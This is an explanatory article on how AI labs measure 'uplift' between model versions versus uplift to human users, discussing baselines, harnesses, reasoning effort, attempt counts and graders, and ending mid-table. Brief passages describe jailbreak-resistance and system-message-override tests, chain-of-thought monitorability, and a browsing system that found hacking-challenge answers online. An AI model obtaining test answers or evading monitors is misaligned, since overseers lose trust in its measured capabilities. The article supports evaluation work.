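# "Uplift" between model versions: how AI labs measure improvement from one release to the next, and what it says about risk

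## What "uplift" means when a lab compares two models

In writing about artificial intelligence, "uplift" means an increase in performance that comes from an AI system. Most safety researchers apply the word to people, measuring, for example, how much further novices with a chatbot get on a laboratory task than novices without one. AI companies sometimes apply it to models, to mean how much higher a new model scores on a test than an earlier one. Both uses appear in the documents that companies publish about the dangers of their models, sometimes a few pages apart, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge what a model lets people do.

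OpenAI's system card for o1 contains clear examples of both. A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the model works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. In much of the card, OpenAI compares o1 with GPT-4o, its earlier general-purpose model.

### OpenAI's wording in the o1 card

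One test consists of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. They concern laboratory experiments that need troubleshooting, they include images, and each has one right answer among several. OpenAI (2024), in the *o1 System Card*, gives o1 a score of 59% and calls this "a meaningful uplift of 18% over GPT-4o". (The 18% is almost certainly 18 percentage points, which would put GPT-4o at 41%.)

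OpenAI makes the same comparison on BioLP-Bench, a published set of short-answer questions about laboratory protocols. o1 and o1-preview show a "meaningful uplift of 13-16%" over GPT-4o. The preview scored 36% and the finished model 33–34%, both below the human expert average of 38.4%. OpenAI and the firm Gryphon Scientific also wrote long-form questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat. o1 and the other o1 models performed well on four of the stages, "often achieving significant uplifts over GPT-4o", but all of them did poorly on the stage of coming up with the idea.

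Outside biology, the word "uplift" appears in two games between models. One is MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword without the other working out what it is. OpenAI reports roughly 20% uplift for the o1 models over GPT-4o in this game.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays a mark who has just received $100 and has instructions to be rational about it. Over 1,000 conversations, the released o1 got a payment 27% of the time, which OpenAI describes as a 3% uplift over a research copy of o1 without the safety training. But the released model took only 4% of all the dollars on offer, while the research copy took 5%. Whether o1 shows an uplift here therefore depends on the measure, and OpenAI used the word for the payment rate, which was higher in the released model.

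In all five cases OpenAI compares one model with another. But the chapter with the virology result also lists a test of whether models provide "meaningful uplift beyond existing resources" in designing new chemical and biological threats. Here uplift means help to a person who wants to design a weapon and already has the published literature. Experts from Signature Science, an organization that works on national security and the life sciences, ran 34 scenarios with the research copy of o1. They rated 22 of them medium risk and 12 low. They found that the model was good at synthesizing published work but gave no significant uplift in designing novel and feasible threats.

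In this chapter, OpenAI reports that o1 gives a meaningful uplift in virology compared with GPT-4o, but no significant uplift in designing new weapons compared with what a person could find without o1. These findings are consistent, but a quick reader could think they contradict each other, because OpenAI uses the same noun for both, and in places the same adjective, without pointing out that the baseline has changed.

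OpenAI also doesn't use the word "uplift" in one passage where a safety researcher would expect it. In what OpenAI calls "expert probing", six biologists answered the long-form questions over a week with access to o1, and all six found it significantly useful beyond the internet.

### What goes into a score

The percentages above are scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the lab runs on a model without human participants. Long-form answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, so OpenAI had another model (an autograder) mark them against a rubric and checked how well its marks agreed with a biosecurity expert's.

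Labs test a model inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. For the hacking challenges in the o1 card, the harness gave o1 a Linux system with security tools, up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt and 12 attempts at each task.

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, and it can change which of two models looks stronger. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, ran an early version of o1 in a simple harness, where it seemed weaker than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the harness slightly, partly by having the system choose among six options at each step. In the adapted harness, o1 scored above the best public model, which had run in the simple one.

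Labs also test unreleased "pre-mitigation" models, which lack the safety training that makes the released, post-mitigation models refuse dangerous requests. Testers learn very little about a model's ability from a refusal. When OpenAI compared o1's answers with those of human experts, it left out the overall results for its released models because they consistently refused on certain stages. Readers therefore have to check which version produced a result. The virology score of 59% comes from the released o1, while the "significant uplifts" on the long-form questions come from pre-mitigation models.

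### Two different subtractions

A plainer name for the quantity in the virology sentence is the gain between versions. It is the newer model's score minus an earlier model's score on the same test:

gain between versions = S(new) − S(old)

Here S(M) is the average score of model M over the test's questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, S(M) is the share of questions that M gets right. The subjects of the experiment are the two models being compared, which answer the same questions under the same scoring rule and, ideally, with the same harness and elicitation effort.

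Human uplift is also a difference, but between people:

human uplift = Ȳ(with the model) − Ȳ(without it)

Ȳ is a group's mean outcome, such as the share of a task that its members finish or the mark that an expert gives their work. One group has the model and the other does not. The task, the time allowed and other resources, such as internet access, are the same for both. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign access to the model at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in skill or motivation. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 experts who run such studies, defines uplift the same way, as the effect of access to an AI system, or of its use, on human performance relative to a control group. The paper contrasts this with evaluation methods that compare AI systems with each other.

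The gain between versions measures the change in the model's own performance, whereas human uplift measures the model's effect on people's performance, much as a medical trial measures a drug's effect on patients.

Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring harmful uplift, proposes the ratio HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the AI system and H is the performance of people alone. It credits Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with using this ratio in its own uplift studies. A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. The choice between ratio and difference can change how the gains of two groups compare. Suppose novices score 10 alone and 20 with a model, while experts go from 60 to 70. The difference is 10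 points for both groups, but the ratio is 2 for the novices and about 1.17 for the experts.

The same framework offers another ratio, HAI / max(H, AI), to test whether a person and a model together beat the better of the two alone. Here, AI is the model's performance by itself. A gain between versions is a change only in AI, while human uplift relates HAI to H. AI could therefore rise by 18 points while HAI stays the same, for example if people lack something the model cannot give them. OpenAI gives an example in the o1 card, where it says that making a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace.

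A lab could also compare versions by measuring how much better people do with the new model than with the old one, but it would still have to test people using them.

### Objections to the word

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that sets out 33 guidelines for trials with people, compares how several organizations use "uplift" and finds that their definitions contradict one another. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the term for bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic's use is similar, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but lacks a methodological definition. According to the paper, OpenAI "rarely employs the term", and when it does, it means changes between model versions rather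 than changes in what people can do. The paper cites the o1 card as evidence.

That is roughly right, but the card only partly supports it. Signature Science's verdict and the question OpenAI set for that test both concern uplift in the human sense, so OpenAI uses the word both ways in one chapter. "Versions" is also a little narrow, because MakeMePay tests o1 against a copy of itself.

OpenAI's o1 system card contains the word "uplift" at least seven times, five of them in comparisons between models, but OpenAI more often writes that one model outperforms another. The o1 models "meaningfully outperform" GPT-4o by at least 11% on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, and o1 outperforms it by 20% on nuclear engineering questions and by 8% on questions about faulty protocols. On 97 multiple-choice questions from its own job interviews, OpenAI describes o1 as "outperforming" GPT-4o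 by 18%. OpenAI calls the same margin an "uplift" on multiple-choice virology questions, and nothing it measured explains the difference in wording.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses "treatment effect" instead of "uplift", partly because "uplift" implies an improvement. Access to an AI system may improve people's performance, worsen it or leave it unchanged, and "treatment effect" covers all three. Paskov and colleagues keep "human uplift" because it is becoming the agreed term, but they concede in a footnote that it is a misnomer, since some studies find no increase in performance.

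The objection also applies to comparisons between models, as the o1 card shows. o1 solved 13% of college-level hacking challenges, compared with 25% for o1-preview. It solved 13% of professional challenges to o1-preview's 16%, and 46% of high-school ones to o1-preview's 50%. OpenAI wrote that o1 "performs comparably or worse", not that it showed negative uplift, and attributed most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following. In a test of political messages, people preferred the pre-mitigation o1's message to GPT-4o's only 47.1% of the time. If a lab writes "uplift" when scores rise and uses another phrase when they fall, a search of its documents for "uplift" will find only the rises. "Gain" also suggests a rise, but as a name for the difference between two scores, it can be negative.

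The paper's other reason is that the word merges different questions. Some researchers study whether AI helps an attacker and others whether it helps an office worker, and both groups call the result uplift. OpenAI also uses the word for a question that doesn't involve people. To catch this kind of confusion, the paper offers a template that any well-scoped claim from a trial should fit: in a given population and task, assignment to AI access caused an estimated change in a human outcome, compared with a stated alternative, over a stated period. OpenAI's virology sentence doesn't fit because it has no population, assignment or human outcome. The paper treats a bad fit as a typical sign of overreach, but that would be harsh on OpenAI here, since the sentence makes no claim about people. The risk is that a reader will infer one.

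(Statisticians use the word in yet another way: "uplift modeling", familiar from marketing, estimates which individuals will respond most to a treatment such as an advertisement, so that a company knows whom to target.)

### System cards since o1

The version sense still appears in later cards for a few months. In January 2025 OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* repeated the virology sentence almost word for word. The card covers o3-mini, which scored 53% on the virology questions, but the "meaningful uplift of 18%" it reports is still o1's. The card also repeats the question about uplift "beyond existing resources", so it too uses the word in both senses.

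Deep research, a system that browses the internet to answer questions, came a month later. Its pre-mitigation version scored 62% on the same virology set, and OpenAI's *deep research system card* calls this a meaningful uplift of 21% over GPT-4o. The released version scored 55%.

The deep research card extends the word further, to a comparison of one system with and without a tool. OpenAI ran the capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges with browsing on and off, and wrote of the "uplift in CTF performance" that browsing seemed to bring. With browsing, the system succeeded in 56.8% of its attempts at college-level challenges. But in many runs it had found hints or whole solutions online, and when OpenAI removed those runs, the figure fell to 39%, within the margin of error of the results without browsing. OpenAI concluded that the uplift came mainly from contamination, meaning that the system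 had got hold of answers to the test.

After that, there are no more clear examples of the version sense. In the card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI warns that a sufficiently detailed answer on biology or cybersecurity may lead to "malicious uplift", which is the human sense. OpenAI's recent descriptions of improvement from one model to the next use plainer wording, without the word "uplift". Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduces the new model's abilities "relative to earlier models". OpenAI called the next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, "a step function better than GPT-5.5", as quoted in *GPT-5.6* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Outside testers also compare models without using the word. SecureBio, which had supplied the virology questions for o1, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* ranks the model above every previously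 tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks.

The limited evidence on other companies suggests that they use "uplift" in the human sense. Both works that describe Anthropic's usage connect the term with what people can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, quotes one policy that defines uplift studies as controlled trials comparing a group with access to a model and a group without. It marks the same policy down for setting its danger line at "material uplift" without giving a number for how much that is. The guidelines paper's comparison of organizations omits Google, so how Google uses the term in its cards remains an open question.

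So the version sense looks uncommon. The clear cases come from three OpenAI cards between December 2024 and February 2025. Two of them share a sentence, and even those cards commonly use "outperform" instead. Labs also compare models without using the word "uplift", so a reader who searches system cards for it will miss most of the comparisons. The reader needs to look for the name of the earlier model. OpenAI gives it explicitly in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), explaining that there was never a GPT-5.3 Thinking, so "the main model to baseline against is GPT-5 ...".

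## Choosing the earlier model to compare against

A gain between versions depends as much on the older model as on the new one. Labs can choose from several reasonable baselines, and the choice can change the size of the gain or even turn it into a loss.

Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor, the last release in the same product line, helps customers decide whether to upgrade and shows engineers what the latest round of training achieved. For o1, the predecessor was o1-preview, released in September 2024. However, small improvements over several releases can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

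Much of the o1 card instead compares the model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship. This comparison was useful to OpenAI's customers, most of whom knew GPT-4o. But it measures all of OpenAI's progress since GPT-4o, including progress that o1-preview had already made. On 87 questions that call for expert nuclear and radiological knowledge, OpenAI found a significant improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview and then stable scores, so o1's gain over GPT-4o on this test was already present in o1-preview.

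A lab that relies on old safety results should care most about the last model that had full safety testing, because labs don't always repeat every test after a small change. Between o1's near-final checkpoint (a saved copy from late in training) and its release, OpenAI improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and decided that its earlier test results still applied. OpenAI's experience with o1-preview suggests some caution here. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which despite its title covers o1-preview and o1-mini, the near-final o1-preview solved 26.7% of high-school hacking challenges and the final version solved 43%. (OpenAI calls the difference a "nontrivial uplift", so its use of the word for versions of a model goes back at least to this card.)

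To show what a new model adds to the world, the baseline should be the best model from any developer. None of the baselines above shows this, because a developer that has fallen behind can report a large gain over its own last model and still offer nothing that people couldn't get elsewhere. METR used the broader comparison for o1, which it compared with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks.

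Labs could also reasonably compare against the best freely downloadable model. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model privately, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. A determined person will therefore always have access to its capabilities, however carefully other labs guard their own models. It is usually weaker than the best closed model, so a new model's gain over it will tend to look larger.

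### o1 against two baselines

In the o1 card, OpenAI measures the biology gains against GPT-4o but compares o1 with o1-preview on the hacking challenges. There, o1 scored 4 points lower than o1-preview on the high-school challenges, 12 lower on the college-level ones and 3 lower on the professional ones.

Hacking is a different skill from virology, so these results alone don't show that the baseline made the difference. Several other tests in the card do, because OpenAI gives results for both baselines:

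| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain over GPT-4o | Gain over o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, ten attempts | at most 18% | 37% | 24% | at least +6 | −13 |
| StrongReject | 22% | 84% | 72% | +50 | −12 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 97% | 63% | 96% | −1 | +33 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 38% | 42% | 47% | +9 | +5 |

MLE-bench scores a model by the share of 75 data-science competitions in which it earns at least a bronze medal. Whether o1 does clearly better or clearly worse depends on which earlier model it is compared with. The same is true on StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists prompts written to get around its refusals.

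On BBQ, a test of social bias, the pattern is reversed, and o1 shows a gain over o1-preview but not over GPT-4o. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so the model should choose "unknown", which o1-preview often failed to do. o1 scored 33 points higher than o1-preview, but this only brought it back to about GPT-4o's level. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is the only one of the four tests on which o1 improved on both earlier models.

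OpenAI attributes the fall in hacking scores to o1-preview's better instruction following, and the web version of the card gives a reason to take that explanation seriously. OpenAI ran the hacking tests, along with its other tests for catastrophic risk, on a near-final checkpoint of o1, then improved the model's instruction following. The o1-preview scores seem to come from that model's final version, so OpenAI was comparing a finished older model with an unfinished new one.

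The results for o1-preview give a rough idea of how much this lowered o1's scores. Between its near-final and final versions, o1-preview gained 16.3 points on high-school challenges, none on college-level ones and 4.8 on professional ones. If o1 had improved by the same amounts, it would have beaten o1-preview at the high-school and professional levels and still trailed by 12 points at the college level. This is only an analogy, since a different model may gain more or less from its last stage of training.

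Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, treats the mismatch as a serious failure. He quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "Roon", who called the released o1 "better than the preview in every meaningful way". That may well be true, but OpenAI's next card reprinted the old hacking scores instead of giving new ones for the released o1. Mowshowitz also quotes a defence that these tests exist to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. If anything, that makes the problem worse, because a lab can rule out danger by testing a model stronger than the one it releases, but not by testing a weaker one.

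According to the web version of the card, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations on the released model, so the weaker checkpoint doesn't account for o1's 12-point fall on StrongReject. Mowshowitz goes too far in suggesting that it explains this result too.

### Baselines that move

A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly after launch. For the persuasion tests in the o1 card, it used the latest production version, which took more user preference data into account, and warned that the results might differ from those in the September card for this reason. In the January 2025 o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) applies the same policy of using the latest version to live models generally.

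The choice of earlier model can greatly change the measured gain. In one test, a system message (standing instructions that rank above anything a user types) tells the model to act as a maths tutor and not to reveal the answer, and a user then tries to trick the model into revealing it. In the o1 card, GPT-4o resists 33% of the time and o1 95%, a gain of 62 points. In the o3-mini card, less than two months later, o1 is still at 95% but GPT-4o is at 62%, a gain of 33 points. Between the two cards, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give system messages priority over users' messages, as it had already trained o1 to do.

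Both figures for GPT-4o are legitimate. The newer one is more useful to a developer choosing a model in January 2025, and the older one is better for measuring how far models have come since a given date. But comparing gains from different cards can mislead. On the tutor test, the published gains over "GPT-4o" were 62 points for o1 and 26 for o3-mini. A reader who saw only these gains would conclude that o3-mini scored 36 points lower than o1. It scored 88%, only 7 points lower, but its gain was measured against the updated GPT-4o.

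A baseline score can also change because the lab changes the test. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that the final o1-preview solved 43% of high-school hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. By December the figures for o1-preview were 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the change to an updated method and wrote that the results "differ slightly", although the college-level score had risen by 25 points. o1 solved 13% of the college-level challenges, which is 13 points above o1-preview's September score but 12 points below its December score. The December score is the right baseline, because OpenAI obtained it with the same method as o1's score.

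Labs sometimes copy old scores instead of rerunning the older model. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI took older models' hacking scores from its earlier cards, noting that they were "for reference only" because it had since repaired under 10% of the challenges. Other tests in the same card use current versions of the older models. o3-mini solved 21% of the college-level hacking challenges, 8 points above o1's old score and 4 points below o1-preview's.

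Labs can fix this by saving a dated copy of the baseline model and running it again whenever the test changes. If a lab also wants to compare with the current version, it can report both comparisons.

### Gaps in a series

Version numbers don't reliably identify a model's predecessor. GPT-5.2 Thinking comes directly before GPT-5.4 Thinking, because the models numbered 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.3-Codex) belong to other product lines. Comparing the two Thinking models therefore measures the change from one release to the next, and OpenAI isn't skipping a model that would make the gain look smaller.

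The right earlier model to compare against depends on size as well as version number. The natural predecessor of o3-mini is o1-mini, another small and fast model, rather than the larger o1. o3-mini scored 6 points lower than o1 on virology, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's models had got worse at it.

Even with a clear main baseline, it helps to look at others. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI uses GPT-5.3-Codex as the baseline for a test of whether the model avoids accidentally destroying a user's data, and finds the two about equal. It also measures how well a second AI model can detect worrying behaviour by reading the first one's chain of thought. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking was slightly easier to monitor in this way than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but somewhat harder than GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier model in the series. A comparison with the predecessor alone would have shown only the improvement.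 (OpenAI suspects that flaws in two of the tests account for much of the decline since GPT-5 Thinking, and it plans to drop both tests until it has fixed them.)

### Matching the safety training

On most ability tests, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Safety training can therefore look like lost ability, and comparing a pre-mitigation model with a post-mitigation one can be badly misleading.

Suppose that a model would answer a share *a* of the questions correctly if it never refused, and that it refuses a share *r* of them regardless of their difficulty. Its score is then

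S = a × (1 − r)

For example, an older pre-mitigation model might never refuse and score 60%. The new model could answer 70% of the questions correctly, but its released version refuses 40% of them, so it scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. The test would then show a loss of 18 points even though the model's ability rose by 10.

Something like this seems to have happened in a test where models had to order synthetic DNA through a web browser. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reports that the pre-mitigation o3-mini succeeded 92% of the time and the released version never did, probably because it refused, though OpenAI doesn't give a reason. The released o1-mini had succeeded 100% of the time. Comparing only the released models therefore makes it look as if o3-mini had lost the ability, although the pre-mitigation version could still do the task almost every time.

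This example also shows that a comparison of ability has to use pre-mitigation models. Comparing two post-mitigation models isn't enough, because the newer one may have had more or stricter safety training. A comparison of the product's safety or usefulness should use the released models, since refusals are part of what customers get.

Pre-mitigation models don't always score higher, however. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the pre-mitigation o3-mini scored 18% and the released version 23%. OpenAI trains its pre-mitigation models differently in the final stage, to be helpful even with unsafe requests, so they differ from the released models in more than their refusals. A cautious tester runs both versions and records the higher score.

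### Four reference models for o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested o1 together before its release. The US institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) lists four reference models: o1-preview, GPT-4o, and the earlier and upgraded versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These include o1's immediate predecessor, OpenAI's previous flagship and a leading competitor, but no freely downloadable model.

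The institutes summarized most results by comparing o1 with whichever of the four reference models did best on that test. This is a demanding standard, because the model o1 had to beat could change from test to test. It is also slightly unfair to o1, since luck affects every score and the highest of four scores is likely to include some good luck.

By that standard, o1 showed little improvement. The US AI Safety Institute found that o1 solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best reference model. o1 solved every challenge that any of the four reference models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. But in the UK institute's own set of challenges, o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best reference model. o1 also scored lower on the UK institute's software engineering tasks (50% against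 67%) and slightly lower on the US institute's test of improving machine-learning models (48% against 49%).

The institutes concluded that o1 performed largely on par with the reference models, except in cryptography. That is a much smaller improvement than OpenAI's double-digit gains over GPT-4o. The stronger baseline must explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the tests also differed and the institutes' copy of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their harness to compensate, but thought a version better suited to tool use might score higher.

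The institutes used the reference models "only to assess the relative capability improvements of o1" and so to help scientists interpret the results. A score of 45% on a set of hacking challenges is hard to interpret without other models' scores. But a finding that o1 is on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't establish that either model is safe, and the institutes didn't claim that it did.

### Choosing by purpose

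A fair test of a product claim compares released models and includes their refusals. The baseline should be the version of the predecessor that customers can use on launch day. If most customers still use an older flagship, that model is a reasonable second baseline, provided the lab names it.

To detect a jump in ability, a lab should compare the new model with the last one that had full safety testing, using a saved copy that nobody has updated since. Both models should be versions from before safety mitigations were added. Also including the immediate predecessor helps show when the jump happened.

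To judge danger, a lab should compare the new model with the strongest model that the people in question can already use, even if another company made it, and separately with the strongest one they can download. The new model should again be tested before safety mitigations are added, and testers should remove the downloadable model's refusals, as a malicious user would. They usually can't do this with a competitor's closed model, so its refusals will lower its score and exaggerate what the new model adds. The lab should therefore report how often the competitor's model refused.

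## Keeping the test the same for both models

A model's score depends on how a lab runs the test as well as on the model. The conditions that matter most are the questions, the harness, the tools, the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), the number of attempts, the grader, and the token limit, which caps how much text the model can read and write. Let S(M, c) be the score of model M under a full set of conditions c. If a lab tested the old model under conditions c₁ and the new one under c₂, the difference between the published scores has two parts:

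S(new, c₂) − S(old, c₁) = [S(new, c₂) − S(old, c₂)] + [S(old, c₂) − S(old, c₁)]

The first bracket is the gain between versions. The second is the effect of the changed conditions on the old model, and the new model has nothing to do with it. Two published scores give only the sum, but a mismatch often leaves traces:

| Condition | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|
| Questions | The reports name different versions of the test, or many models' scores jump after an update |
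| Harness | One model has two very different scores on the same test |
| Tools | A score drops when testers block the internet or other places where the model could find answers |
| Reasoning effort | The labels after the models' names differ ("high", "max"), or one report gives no label |
| Attempts | One report counts a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds, while the other allows one try |
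| Token limit | Many of the older model's runs stop before it gives an answer |
| Grader | The same old answers get different marks from the new grader |

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to human players. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results on the same day for OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness on the same set of games.

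The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI had already tried these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

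ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On ARC Prize's Standard harness, Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16% and Astra scores 62.7%, a lead of about 33 points for Astra. ARC Prize regards this harness as its like-for-like test because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Using Astra's 99.9% score instead would put the lead at about 70 points, but more than half of that would come from the difference in harness.

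Much of the press made this mistake with GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which comes from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from a semi-private set.

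Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger harness effect, with Opus 5 scoring 99.95% using the company's open-source harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the score is comparable with ARC Prize's results only if it comes from the same games. Taken at face value, it would put Opus 5 about 37 points ahead of Astra's Standard score.

### The same harness or each model's best

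OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings its customers use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and they work that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests Sol under conditions that few customers encounter. Using the same harness for both models may also favor one of them, because discarding hidden reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it more.

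ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it allows comparisons across companies, and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also chose a uniform setup for its public dashboard, and it tests every model with one setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

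When each model gets its own best harness, outsiders can't easily check whether the testers worked equally hard on each. METR's early tests of o1 had this weakness, because METR adapted the harness for o1 but not for the public model that o1 then overtook. Some harnesses also do part of the task. In a third setup, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox in which it could run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers, search algorithms and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize says readers should treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

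Two versions from one lab can usually both run in both harnesses, so there is less need to choose between the harnesses. Running both gives four scores and two gains, one for each harness. If the gains are similar, the choice of harness matters little. If the new model leads only in the richer harness, it has probably become better at using that harness's memory or tools, which is a real but narrower improvement. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, with a label for each.

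A lab that is trying to rule out danger should give more weight to results from each model's best harness, since a determined attacker would look for that harness too. The lab should spend as much time improving the old model's harness as the new one's. Otherwise, part of the measured gain will come from the extra work on the new model's harness.

### Reasoning effort, attempts and limits

The effect of reasoning effort on Astra's score also depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to max adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than 1 with the Provider Adapter. More effort can also lower the score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. A lab therefore can't correct for a mismatch in effort by adding a fixed number of points.

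OpenAI deliberately sets the model's effort differently for different kinds of test. In August 2026 it released new versions of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, where some paying users can set the effort with a slider. For the system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum effort to show the most the model can do. It tested safety behaviour, such as refusing disallowed requests, at the lowest setting that users get, which covers the vast majority of ordinary use.

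Each choice makes sense for its own purpose, but the two sets of scores come from different effort settings. A good refusal score at the lowest effort doesn't show that the model refuses as reliably at maximum effort, where it is most capable. A safety improvement over the previous version at low effort also may not hold at high effort.

A new model can use much more computation than an old one even when both are set to "maximum" effort. Customers get that extra computation, so it is fair to include it when comparing products. To find out whether the model itself has improved, a lab should also compare the two with each using the same number of tokens.

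(OpenAI describes the maximum-effort results as an "upper bound" in one part of the card and as a "lower bound" in another. The second is more accurate, because better prompts or further training could bring out abilities that the tests missed.)

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

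1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts would score 10% if given one attempt per challenge and about 72% if given 12, which is how many OpenAI gave o1 on its hacking challenges. If the old model had one attempt and the new one had 12, the new model would appear to be about 62 points better even if the two were identical.

The effects of attempts, tools and computation are hard to separate when a lab doesn't describe its setup. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. One score was at most 10% and the other was at least 25%. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, got 11% when it tested o3-mini at high effort. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch said that the institute didn't know what caused the higher scores. Possible causes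 were extra computation, tools, scaffolding and a majority vote over many answers.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, each model gets the same prompt and can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. At 660,000 tokens the harness makes the model submit an answer, and at 1,000,000 the conversation ends. A model that hasn't answered by then scores zero on the problem, so the same limits can lower the score of a model that uses more tokens than another, even if both could solve the problem.

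For a newer test based on unsolved problems, Epoch AI instead gives each model one attempt per problem, 72 hours and $300. A dollar budget is a useful limit for buyers but less stable over time, because a later model gets more computation for the same money if the price of computation falls.

### The grader

A change of grader can look like a change in the model. Suppose a grader marks every answer *b* points too high or too low. If the same grader marks both models, *b* cancels when a lab subtracts one score from the other. If a grader with error b₁ marked the old model and a grader with error b₂ marks the new one, the measured difference is the true gain plus (b₂ − b₁).

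In *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), the independent researcher Sunkavalli measured how large that term can be when the graders are language models. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English student essays from an older grading competition. Each model marked each essay at least three times, except one that never marked the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

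The panel included five pairs of an older and a newer grader from the same company. Because both graders in a pair marked the same essays, any change in the average came from the grader:

| Change of grader | Shift in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
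| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

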